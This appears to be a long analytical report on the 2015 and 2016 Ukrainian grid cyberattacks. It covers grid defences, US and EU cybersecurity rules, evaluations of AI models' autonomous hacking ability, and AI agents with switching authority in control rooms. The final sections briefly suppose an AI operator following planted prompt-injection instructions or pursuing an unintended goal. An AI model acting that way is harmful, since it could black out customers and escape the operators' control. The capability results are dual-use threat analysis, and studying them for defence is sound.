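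ICS-CERT recommends that the utility's own operators open each remote connection for a limited time, after which it closes automatically. The procedure would resemble the one workers use to lock off a machine's power during repairs. ICS-CERT would also ban permanent supplier connections and apply the same rules to suppliers and employees.

Giving the control network its own accounts addresses an earlier step in the attack, because an intruder who takes over the office's login server then gains no passwords that work on the control network. This might have helped at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, where the intruders compromised that server, but not at Kyivoblenergo if they captured passwords as engineers logged in to the control network.

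A one-way link is a stricter barrier, because the control network's side has only a transmitter and the office's side has only a receiver. ICS-CERT prefers this to "read-only" accounts, because an intruder who can change software permissions still can't reverse the hardware. However, the link also prevents engineers from repairing distant equipment from their desks, though they can still monitor it.

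The one-way link also has to be the only connection between the office and control networks. Ukrenergo had a machine connected to both, which would have let attackers bypass such a link. The oblenergos had firewalls between the two networks, so the claim in a student paper, *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Vanlyssel, 2024), that nothing separated them in Ukraine is too strong.

### Noticing the intruders

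Of the defences in the table, only monitoring would have given both sets of victims a good chance of stopping the attacks, and only if somebody had acted on the warnings. In both attacks the intruders created new accounts well before the blackout. At Ukrenergo they also tried one password on more than 100 machines, which few legitimate users do.

Intruders can switch off a machine's event log, as they did at Ukrenergo. Copying logs to a separate system as they are written, as E-ISAC and SANS recommend, would have preserved the record of the new accounts. If a machine suddenly stops sending entries, that can also be a warning.

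Network traffic can also reveal an attacker loading new firmware onto a device. The upload causes a spike that E-ISAC and SANS consider easy to spot, even without a record of normal traffic. The 2015 intruders would have caused such spikes when they ruined the converters, but by then the breakers were already opening.

Intruders may also try out a few commands before an attack, so E-ISAC and SANS advise security staff to ask dispatchers about anything odd. The Foundation for Resilient Societies' *Petition for Rulemaking to Require an Enhanced Reliability Standard* (2017), from a US advocacy group, suggests comparing the mechanical counter on a breaker with the software's log. If the breaker has moved more often than the log shows, someone may have been practising, since a remote intruder can edit the log but not the counter.

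There is little direct evidence that monitoring worked in Ukraine. Of the six organisations that ICS-CERT's team interviewed, the only one that followed ICS-CERT's monitoring advice had no outage, but two others had none either. Intruders had entered all six, and ICS-CERT doesn't report that monitoring led anyone to remove them. Some of the three organisations without outages were outside the power sector and may have had no breakers to open. The warning signs in the logs are much better evidence for monitoring than this comparison.

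### The dispute over approved-program lists

An approved-program list lets a computer run only the programs its owner has chosen, so it blocks even malware that antivirus software doesn't recognise.

ICS-CERT wrote that a list of approved programs would have stopped BlackEnergy and the other backdoors when they tried to run. Even if the list had missed them, it would have stopped the wiper KillDisk and limited the damage. E-ISAC and SANS replied eleven days later that a list "would not have deterred or prevented" the attack on the control systems. The intruders mostly used the companies' own remote-access tools, which would have been on the list. At Kyivoblenergo they used an outside computer, which the company's list would not have covered.

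Both statements can be true, because one is about malware and the other is about switching. The disagreement is over whether blocking the malware would have stopped the attack early enough. If BlackEnergy gave the intruders their only way in, stopping it in the spring of 2015 would have prevented the rest. But it ran on office computers, where E-ISAC and SANS think allowlists are harder to maintain, and a group with months to work could have tricked employees into giving up their passwords without any malware. E-ISAC and SANS have the better argument about the blackout itself, but ICS-CERT's point about KillDisk matters for the recovery, because blocking it would have saved more of the companies' computers.

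Lists of approved programs look much more useful against the 2016 attack. ICS-CERT considers database servers and operator consoles ideal for them, because the software on these machines seldom changes. The Ukrenergo intruders used database servers to distribute Industroyer. A list enforced against every part of Industroyer should have blocked it, although intruders with administrator rights might have switched the list off, as they did with the event log. Some control-system vendors don't approve of listing software on their products, and a utility that installs it anyway may lose their support.

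By October 2022 Sandworm was using a victim's own SCADA software to send commands, and a list of approved programs would have allowed that software to run.

### Stopping the commands

Limits on what each user may switch can reduce the harm if an intruder reaches the control software through one console, but they help much less when the consoles share a weakness. E-ISAC and SANS explain that some products tie these limits to the user name, some to the workstation and some to both. Limits tied to both would have been especially useful at Kyivoblenergo, because a stolen login would not have worked from an unknown computer unless the intruders could also imitate a known one. E-ISAC and SANS also suggest requiring confirmation before the software opens a breaker. An intruder in control of the screen could give that confirmation, so the request would have to go to another person or device.

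Industroyer bypassed all such limits by sending its own messages to substation equipment. Authenticating commands is a defence against this. Under IEC 62351, a family of security standards for grid communication, the control centre and the substation device hold digital certificates. The device can use them to check that a command came from a legitimate control centre (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, 2026).

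This might have stopped Industroyer, but not certainly, because the malware was designed to run on the computer that normally communicates with the RTU, and that computer would have held a valid key. An intruder with administrator rights might have used the key unless it was in separate hardware that only the legitimate program could use.

Certificates also need upkeep. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues point out that renewing a certificate or cancelling a stolen one may require a visit to a remote substation, and that many older devices don't support certificates at all.

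Cutting remote access is a cruder defence. One regional power company did this in time to save only one substation, and E-ISAC and SANS recommend rehearsing the step. The attackers in 2015 disconnected nearly one substation a minute, so every ten minutes by which a company cut access sooner would have spared about ten substations. Based on Idaho National Laboratory's times, a warning from the companies already under attack could have given the last one about half an hour to cut its remote access.

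At Ukrenergo, staff would instead have had to cut the link between the control room and the substation. Whitehead and colleagues recommend building such cut-off points at several levels and setting up protective relays to keep working when staff isolate them. Once the link is cut, a crew can close the breakers without the malware reopening them.

### Keeping a way to work by hand

Manual operation, the last resort, depends on hand controls that still work and people who know how to use them. ICS-CERT advises utilities to write and practise plans for when attackers are using the control system against them. E-ISAC and SANS also recommend spare converters and a separate communication system for emergencies. ICS-CERT also recommends devices that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which could have protected the converters and shortened the months of manual operation.

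American legislators took an interest in older technology. Four senators introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016, less than six months after the oblenergo blackout. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources wrote in its report on a later version, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), that the 2015 attack could have been worse and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

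The Act passed in December 2019 as part of a defence budget law. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* summarises its two main requirements: a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, and a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", or designing equipment so that an intruder can do only limited harm. Utility Dive reports that the pilot was to study "analog and nondigital control systems". These could include a hand switch that is wired directly to a breaker and can't be operated over a network. Electrical Contractor reports that researchers would also test physical controls and purpose-built control systems, and that the energy secretary would tell Congress whether the methods were feasible.

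The Act never required companies to install any of this, and in 2026 it doesn't oblige any utility to keep hand controls or the crews to work them. Companies took part voluntarily, and the bill gave no agency new power to regulate. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group and reports. It focused on companies whose failure could do serious national harm, which would leave out many local distributors.

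### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested recovery from a far worse attack than either of Ukraine's. In its scenario, a whole region had lost power and operators had to restart the grid without electricity from outside, a process called a black start. T&D World's *Situational awareness for black start recovery* notes that nobody had ever attempted a black start after a cyberattack, when telephones and the internet might also be down.

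DARPA's programme ran from 2016 to 2020 and included seven exercises. The main ones took place on Plum Island, off the eastern end of Long Island, where DARPA could separate part of the local grid from the mainland. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes a chain of miniature substations. A generator powered one mock utility, which then powered the next, until electricity reached a "critical asset". Staff from real utilities did the switching while a team of hackers attacked them.

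The equipment carried real power, at 13.2 kilovolts according to E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*. Defense One (2018) reports that in the seven-day exercise of November 2018, operators could supply the asset only by routing power from the one utility still running, which they also had to keep free of malware. CyberScoop describes two mock utilities trying to synchronise their systems under renewed attack.

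Much of the work was about false readings. If a screen shows that a dead substation has power, nobody goes to restore it. DARPA therefore paid for tools that check the state of the grid independently of the utility's SCADA. One sensor picked up the radio waves that a controller gives off and raised an alarm when they didn't match those produced by the controller's normal software. It wasn't ready for field conditions in its first exercise, but by the last one it was sending warnings to the teams.

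In the final exercise, in October 2020, utility and National Guard volunteers ran the tools instead of researchers. DARPA took this as a sign that the tools were practical, and said they had proved able to detect threats on the grid. However, DARPA was judging its own programme, and its assessment includes no detection rates or restoration times. The tests also took place on a small grid whose operators knew an attack was coming.

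DARPA listed two remaining problems. Investigators have no standard way to examine grid devices after an attack, and utilities that lose SCADA have to fall back on manual procedures. The senators saw manual operation as a strength, but DARPA saw it as a bottleneck because it was considering a larger blackout. The oblenergos' crews could close their breakers onto a live transmission network. Engineers who restart a whole region also have to work out how much load the grid can bear at each step, and DARPA says that building the models for this by hand can take weeks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that builds them in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

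The programme ended in December 2020. DARPA expected the test grid's design and the exercise format to pass to the Department of Energy, which said it would examine where to use similar test grids.

### North American rules and local distributors

Large North American power companies must follow the cybersecurity standards that NERC writes and FERC approves. Auditors check compliance, and companies that fail can face fines. The standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact by how much their loss could harm the bulk electric system (broadly, the large power stations and the transmission network). Most systems are in the low category, which has the fewest requirements.

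The Foundation for Resilient Societies argued in January 2017 that this left a gap, because attacking many low-impact sites at once could do more harm than attacking one high-impact site. It asked FERC to require companies to detect, report and remove malware. It noted that NERC had counted no reportable cyber incidents on the bulk power system in 2015, while a government team had responded to 46 incidents in the energy sector that fiscal year. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the energy sector also includes oil and gas, but NERC's count of zero suggests that the reporting threshold was high.

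FERC has since accepted the argument about many small sites. In March 2026, three months after the attack on Poland's wind and solar farms, it approved a stricter standard for low-impact systems. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic to or from these sites. The change was slow, following a NERC review from October 2022. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but a separate plan sets when companies must comply.

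The standard would have only partly addressed the 2015 attack. The oblenergos' VPN already authenticated users by password, and FERC's description of the new requirement doesn't mention a second factor. The standard's clearer benefit is in detection. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that detecting an intruder achieves little if nobody has to respond. FERC declined to add new response duties, noting that companies already need incident response plans and that NERC's January 2026 roadmap recommends better guidance on them.

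Local distribution is the larger gap. FERC counts 1,673 companies under the new standard, but only "certain distribution providers" are among them. The standard is meant to prevent instability in the bulk electric system, which the oblenergo blackout did not threaten. An American distributor of similar size could therefore lose dozens of substations in the same way without having been subject to these rules. Cost is a weak objection for the smaller companies that are covered, because FERC estimates about $34,000 each, including three years of paperwork.

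### The EU's electricity rules

The EU has a general cybersecurity law, NIS2, and a newer code specifically for electricity. According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, NIS2 requires energy companies to manage risks such as weak access control and makes senior managers personally liable for failures. It doesn't prescribe technical standards, so it wouldn't by itself require a distributor to use a one-way link or authenticated commands.

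The electricity code is supposed to be more specific. It came into force on 13 June 2024, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)*, a page from Austria's transmission company, APG. The code, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), applies mainly to companies whose failure would affect flows of electricity between countries. National authorities identify these companies, and the more important ones will have to meet stricter controls. Industrial News' *The EU’s new cybersecurity network code unpacked* reports that the underlying risk assessments will be repeated every three years.

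Most of this is still being developed. Until the binding controls exist, companies only "shall strive" to apply a provisional list of standards (EU DSO Entity, *Provisional list of standards*, 2025). In January 2026 ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, published guidance on measuring companies' cybersecurity performance, and it describes the data they submit as voluntary (ACER, 2026). National authorities may inspect the most critical companies, but a timeline from ENTSO-E, the association of transmission operators, runs to 2033 (ENTSO-E, 2025).

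An EU distributor similar to Kyivoblenergo might fall outside the EU's cybersecurity code for electricity if its failure wouldn't disturb cross-border flows, though NIS2 could still apply to it. Neither law binds Ukrainian utilities, because Ukraine is outside the EU. But the code's preamble asks the EU to help neighbouring countries connected to the European grid apply similar rules, and Ukraine has been connected since March 2022.

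## Whether AI systems could carry out such an attack

By December 2026, AI systems could do much of the work that took the intruders in Ukraine the longest, which was moving from computer to computer through a company's network. There is much less evidence about the later steps, which require understanding a particular utility's controls and switching real equipment. None of the tests described below covers a whole attack on a utility with defenders on duty. In the documented intrusions that involved AI, it helped with scripts and reconnaissance but did not cause a blackout.

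### What the attacks demanded of people

| Demand | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside the networks | At least six months | At least two months, including 16 days after the intruders created accounts on a machine connected to the control network |
| Learning the controls | Three different DMS products | The protocols and device addresses at one substation |
| People during the switching | Several at once, or about 20 in Lee and Conway's account | Perhaps none, because a timer could start the malware |
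| Rehearsal | Probable tests of the methods | Very likely access to the same specialised equipment |

Nobody has published the size of either team, so the total effort is unknown, but the switching was a small part of it. Twenty people working for 45 minutes would put in 15 hours in total, while one person working full time for six months would put in about 1,000. An AI system would have saved the 2015 attackers very little work by doing only the switching, and far more by shortening the months of preparation.

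### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how well they do this kind of work on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models from the American company OpenAI solved the institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, in every completed run.

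Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the IT network of an invented firm that does sensitive commercial research, so despite its name, it doesn't represent a power company. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. It left none in Zero Energy, and it followed many of the defensive practices a careful company would use.

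| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 runs, which would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of happening if its true success rate on this network were below 78 percent. The result is therefore very reliable for Zero Energy, but another network might have defences that the model handles worse.

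Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack, and they matter to different degrees for a power company.

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. That is a serious gap in the evidence when considering an attack on a well-run company, but it matters less for the Ukrainian victims, who missed new accounts in their networks for days or weeks.

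A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In 2015 the intruders gained their foothold when an employee opened an attachment, which was probably one of the easier steps in the attack. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately.

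The third condition is that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI keeps these on for the public and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. A state hacking group might instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. AISI has found that such models trail the best ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks would appear between about March and June 2027, since OpenAI launched Astra in mid-November. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps of 2026.

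OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. It defines this as the ability to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's result supports the second half of the definition. Evidence on the first half is more mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. Each rate was at least double that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

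### The range with industrial equipment

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, failed to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A few weeks later, a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had finished the range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over the same period, the model's score rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this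 attack would take a person 20 hours.

Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to the Ukrainian attacks, and it shows that a model can get from an office-type network to industrial controls and complete the attack. But the test used a small network with no defenders, and the model started with access. The result also came from an older model in May, so AI could probably do more by December.

A success rate of 3 in 10 means different things in a test and in a real network. With unlimited free attempts, the model would almost certainly succeed in the end, and its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert somebody. Suppose each failure carries a chance d that the owner discovers the intruder and shuts it out for good. The chance that the model succeeds before that happens is then

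0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × (1 − d))

This comes to 68 percent if d is one in five and 46 percent if d is one in two. AISI's ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, and a model that had to avoid them might have needed longer or failed more often. This is another reason to value monitoring, since any failed attempt could then expose the attacker.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring were well ahead of the new trend. The tasks are self-contained exercises in breaking into computer systems. They cover only some of the skills a real attack needs and don't test the ability to operate a substation.

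### Understanding the controls

In 2015, the intruders had to learn how three companies had set up their control software. Help with this would be useful to attackers, because many who reach industrial equipment don't seem to know what to do with it.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a food plant where intruders changed the central controller's password and locked the operators out. In a separate case, an attacker wiped a controller's configuration. Neither action takes much understanding of the machinery. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky say many modern attempts on industrial systems "appear either timid, lazy, or clumsy". The attack on the Polish wind and solar farms fits this description, since the attackers left the breakers closed.

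An AI model could plausibly supply some of the missing knowledge, because it can explain a published industrial protocol or a product manual to someone who has never worked at a utility. But much of what an attacker needs is specific to one company, such as which number in a list stands for which breaker, and is in that company's own files. An AI system that obtained those files could presumably read them much faster than a person, though this is an inference from what models do with other documents. The AISI results count steps through a network and don't separately measure how well a model understands a grid.

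Some direct evidence comes from defenders. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate cyber attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that this took far less time than it would have without Claude. The researchers were experts who had the simulation in front of them, so the example shows that AI sped up the work of people who already understood the plant, but not that a beginner could have done the same.

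### Many operators, and equipment to practise on

Of the four demands, the need for several operators is the easiest for AI to remove, because one person can start many copies of a model. Seventeen copies, one for each dispatch centre that the intruders compromised in 2015, would cost about $2,900 at Zero Energy's median price for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is loose because breaking into a network is a different job from operating a control room, but the cost would deter almost no one.

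Industroyer had already removed most of this demand without AI. An AI operator could add the ability to react to problems. When staff at one oblenergo disabled the intruders' account in 2015, the intruders carried on with another. A fixed program can handle only the problems its developers foresaw, and Industroyer contained programming mistakes that its developers had not foreseen. In Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

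However, using an AI model to react to events during an attack would bring back a weakness that Industroyer avoided, the need for an outside connection. The most capable models run in large data centres, so if staff cut the connection between the model and the victim's network, the attack would stop, as it would have in 2015. An attacker could instead place a smaller model inside the network, but it would probably be less capable, and control-room computers are seldom built to run one.

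Practice is harder to replace. The models in Zero Energy could fail and try again without consequences, but an attacker who tries out a switching command on a live grid may move a breaker, which dispatchers can see. The attacker would therefore need matching equipment or an accurate simulation to practise on. The 2024 tests of Industroyer showed why a close match matters, because a module that worked on one maker's device mostly failed on another's. A model could find such errors sooner if it had the devices to test against, but it can't learn from documents alone how a particular device departs from its standard.

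Attackers can sometimes avoid the problem by sending commands through the utility's own control software, as Sandworm did in October 2022. An AI system that reached such software would have the same advantage.

### Asking AI to repeat the 2015 attack

In September 2026, researchers from the defence company Lockheed Martin and Aalto University in Finland set AI agents to attack a model of a Ukrainian distributor's network and checked whether the agents would choose the same route as the real intruders (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, 2026).

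The distributor, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, has never published the layout of its control network, so the researchers assumed one. They gave part of it equipment from around 2015 and part newer equipment. A program then listed the known flaws in each component, and these flaws became the moves available to the agents.

The agents learned by reinforcement and were not language models like the ones AISI tested. They tried sequences of moves in a simulation over many thousands of rounds, and the researchers rewarded them for getting past a protection, gaining higher privileges and running unauthorised commands. The researchers restricted the agents to techniques that investigators had already attributed to Sandworm.

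The best sequence achieved all three goals on one machine near the edge of the network. In the model, each of the three steps had a 0.77 chance of success, so the whole sequence had a chance of 0.77³, or about 0.46. The best alternative, on a machine with different software, had a 0.44 chance.

Herttuainen and colleagues at Aalto analysed the same network with an attack graph, a map in which each arrow is a possible step from one piece of software to another and has a probability. They report that the two methods agreed with each other and with the record of the 2015 attack, and they take this as a sign that both could help predict future attacks.

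That conclusion is much too strong. Both methods assumed the same network and the same list of flaws in it, so some agreement was likely. The agents' resemblance to Sandworm is even less surprising, because the researchers had built Sandworm's known techniques into the rules.

The details the paper gives also match the real attack poorly. The agents' best sequence exploits a software flaw whose catalogue number dates from 2016, after the blackout, whereas the real intruders logged in with stolen passwords. The agents' task ended with entry into the control network, so they never had to find or open a breaker. Multiplying the three probabilities is also doubtful, because all three steps use the same flaw on the same machine, so an attacker who succeeds at the first may be nearly certain to succeed at the others.

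A companion paper, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026), compared four systems for rating flaws on the same reconstructed network and found high disagreement among them. This disagreement makes the probabilities even less reliable, because they depend on such ratings and another system might have sent the agents somewhere else.

The 2015 attack is one of the best-documented in the field, so even a perfect match would prove little. A language model's training data very likely includes descriptions of it, and researchers who design a reconstruction already know how the attack unfolded. A prediction about a network whose weaknesses nobody had yet described would be much better evidence. Zero Energy comes closer to that, since even its builders had not planned a way in.

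The attack graph may still be useful to defenders. The researchers removed all the flaws from one machine at a time and recalculated the harm. Securing a machine near the entry point helped most. A database server had the highest exposure in most of the calculations, but fixing it did nothing to protect the final target because the server wasn't on any route to that target.

### AI in real intrusions

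The clearest official report of AI in attacks on industrial equipment dates from August 2026, when the NSA and other US agencies issued a joint warning. NSA (2026) said that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against industrial controllers in the United States, in sectors including electricity generation and distribution. According to *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the attackers were mainly exploring, building tools and testing them, and the agencies had not confirmed destructive attacks.

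This shows AI being used in the early stage of an attack, the stage that took months in Ukraine. It doesn't show that the scripts worked better than ones a person would have written. The Polish wiper, which a language model probably wrote, is a less significant example because people have been writing wipers for years.

The US cyber agency CISA says AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, according to *AI Attacks on OT*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The documented cases fit this view, but they may give an incomplete picture because investigators notice AI mostly when it leaves traces in code. An intruder who asked a model to explain a substation diagram might leave no evidence of this in the victim's network.

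Speed and scale alone could matter a great deal. Utilities have often been safe because few people had the time and skill to attack them. An attack that once took a state's hacking unit half a year might become possible for a smaller group, or the same unit might prepare attacks on dozens of companies at once.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, studied five disruptive cyber operations against Ukraine, including both blackouts. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argued that such operations tend to disappoint because attackers who gain speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it begins, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how well the attacker can steer the hacked systems and the consequences.

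The attacker works through equipment that belongs to somebody else, and the owner can shut out an intruder who is discovered. The attacker therefore has to learn the system quietly, which takes time. An attacker who hurries understands less and makes more mistakes. Doing more harm requires reaching more machines or better-protected ones, and each of them adds to the time needed and the risk of discovery.

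The 2015 attack was slow and well controlled, but its effect on the national grid was small. In 2016 the attackers tried something more ambitious and lost some control because of their own programming errors. NotPetya, a destructive program released in Ukraine in 2017, did enormous damage but spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Later attacks also fit this pattern fairly well. In Poland the attackers reached many wind and solar farms but did not stop any of them from generating power.

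The argument can explain almost any disappointing attack after the fact, because the record would look the same whether the trade-off had limited the attackers or they had wanted only a small demonstration. Five operations in one conflict are also a narrow basis for a general rule. Still, the mechanism is convincing because it follows from the need to stay hidden while learning an unfamiliar system.

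AI most clearly improves speed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than a day for a network that AISI had expected to stay difficult for some time, and its speed didn't lead to failed runs. If attackers can learn a network in days, they can use the saved time to reach more substations or prepare more carefully. AI would then ease the trade-off but not remove it, because the attackers would still have to choose how to use that time.

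AI's effect on an attacker's control over the operation is harder to judge. A model that notices and corrects its errors would have helped the 2016 attackers. But someone who hands an operation to dozens of copies of a model can't follow everything they do, and a mistake by one copy could expose them all. Defenders can also use AI to search for the same weaknesses and watch for unusual behaviour, which would shorten the time an intruder has. No test has yet put a capable AI attacker against a capable defence on a utility's network, so there is no good evidence about which side gains more.

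### What AI can't speed up

Some of the months spent preparing the Ukraine attacks were probably waiting time. An attacker may have to wait for an employee to open an email or for an engineer to log in to the right machine. A faster model wouldn't shorten that wait unless it found another way in.

AI also can't operate a breaker that has no remote control, or send a command back through a one-way link. A more capable intruder in one Ukrainian dispatch centre could still have switched off only a few substations, unless it found a way into other centres.

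Faster switching would have made little difference to the 2015 blackout. The intruders took about an hour to open the breakers, so opening them all instantly would have lengthened a customer's outage by an hour at most. The rest of the outage depended on how quickly crews could reach the substations. Speed matters more on a transmission network, but an ordinary script can send commands quickly without AI.

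Lasting damage to the grid also depends on physical conditions. An AI system could look for a time when the grid was under strain, but it couldn't make the weather colder or take away another utility's spare generators.

Repair is slow for physical reasons too, which helps the attacker. If an AI system ruined the converters at ten times as many substations as the intruders did in 2015, the companies would need ten times as many replacements and engineer visits.

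## AI systems with authority in grid control rooms

If a utility connects an AI system to its grid controls and gives it permission to operate breakers, the system could cause a blackout without a stolen password or malware.

In the 2015 attack on Kyivoblenergo, the intruders logged in to the distribution management system with a valid account, using their own copy of its client software, so the server treated their commands as a dispatcher's. An AI system with its own account on that server would have had the same authority from the day the company switched it on.

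An AI system with an authorised account would pass most of the checks that might have stopped the 2015 and 2016 attacks, such as a second login factor, a list of approved programs and authenticated commands, because these test whether a user or program is authorised. The utility would have to rely on limiting which breakers the account can operate, requiring a person's approval, monitoring the system and being able to cut it off.

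The comparison is limited because the 2015 intruders were outsiders who used stolen credentials to cause a blackout deliberately. An AI system might send a harmful command because it misjudged the state of the grid, or because it followed instructions that an outsider had planted in the material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. It might also pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it, in which case it would resemble an employee who abuses a valid login more than the intruders. But several utilities can use the same AI model, so one flaw could affect them all, much as shared weaknesses did at the Polish wind and solar farms.

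Staff might also be slower to notice an attack. In 2015, dispatchers knew something was wrong when cursors moved by themselves, but in a control room where software sends commands every day, an attacker's command would not look strange.

### Advice to dispatchers

In 2026 most AI in grid control rooms forecasts demand, sorts information or recommends actions, and a person decides what to do.

The California ISO, which runs most of California's transmission grid, uses AI to review planned outages, in which owners take generators or lines out of service for work. Khuhro describes the system in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, written for OATI, which built the system. The operator receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, AI agents analyse more than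 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Another agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and keep final authority.

OATI has an interest in making the results sound good but less reason to understate how much the agents can do, so its description of who makes the decisions is fairly credible. Latitude Media reports that the pilot began with several months of listening sessions with more than 200 of the operator's staff.

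Other American projects have similar aims. In its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for its operators. EPRI (2026), the industry's research institute, offers a language-model tool that sorts control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents eGridGPT, a US national laboratory's system that recommends actions to operators. The US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

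Britain's system operator, NESO, is at an earlier stage. Its staff schedule power stations up to a day ahead through a largely manual process of 47 steps. The aim of NESO's £1 million *Volta* project was to learn whether an AI adviser could recommend those schedules. The roadmap in Ahmadi's *Volta programme* includes a period of "shadowing", in which new forecasting and scheduling tools run alongside the existing process in the control room.

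NESO's longer-term plans allow for more automation. Ahmadi's slides describe software that would create instructions for generators, with "enhanced or automated" support for operators' decisions. NESO is designing this software with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, according to NESO's *The Volta programme*. The instructions would change the output of power stations and batteries but would not open breakers. Badly wrong instructions could still upset the balance between generation and consumption.

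An AI system that only advises can't open a breaker, but its errors can mislead the dispatcher who does. If it leaves an important alarm out of its summary, a dispatcher who relies on the summary can miss part of what is happening on the grid while every screen appears to work. If it reports a fault that doesn't exist, a dispatcher could disconnect a healthy line.

### A Chinese system that issues commands

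Chinese utilities have similar assistants. China Daily (2025) describes Qihang, a "virtual chief dispatcher" at State Grid Jiaxing, a distributor in Zhejiang province. It detects anomalies, makes phone calls and prepares work orders. Hours after a typhoon reached the province in July 2025, a human dispatcher used it to deal with a tripped line. The company says Qihang reduced the time dispatchers spent looking up information by 30 percent in a pilot.

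Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a newer pilot in the same province that goes further. It uses an AI agent in Xinchang County trained by reinforcement learning, like the agents in the Lockheed Martin study. On 12 June 2026, local solar panels were producing so much power that it flowed backwards through the network. The agent ended the reverse flow by sending commands to stop hydropower units and automatically changing how two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines were operating.

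This is the clearest case here of an AI system acting on a live grid. Changing how a line operates usually means opening or closing switches, so the agent probably had some switching authority. Xinhua does not mention a dispatcher approving the commands, and "instantly" and "automatically" suggest that nobody did. But the report is short and relies on the company's account, so it is weak evidence of how approval worked.

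The Xinchang agent's known actions were also small. It adjusted five lines in one county, whereas the simulated North American grid usually survived the loss of about 100 devices. The company plans to use the system more widely in the province. The harm it could do would then depend on whether each county's agent could operate only that county's equipment.

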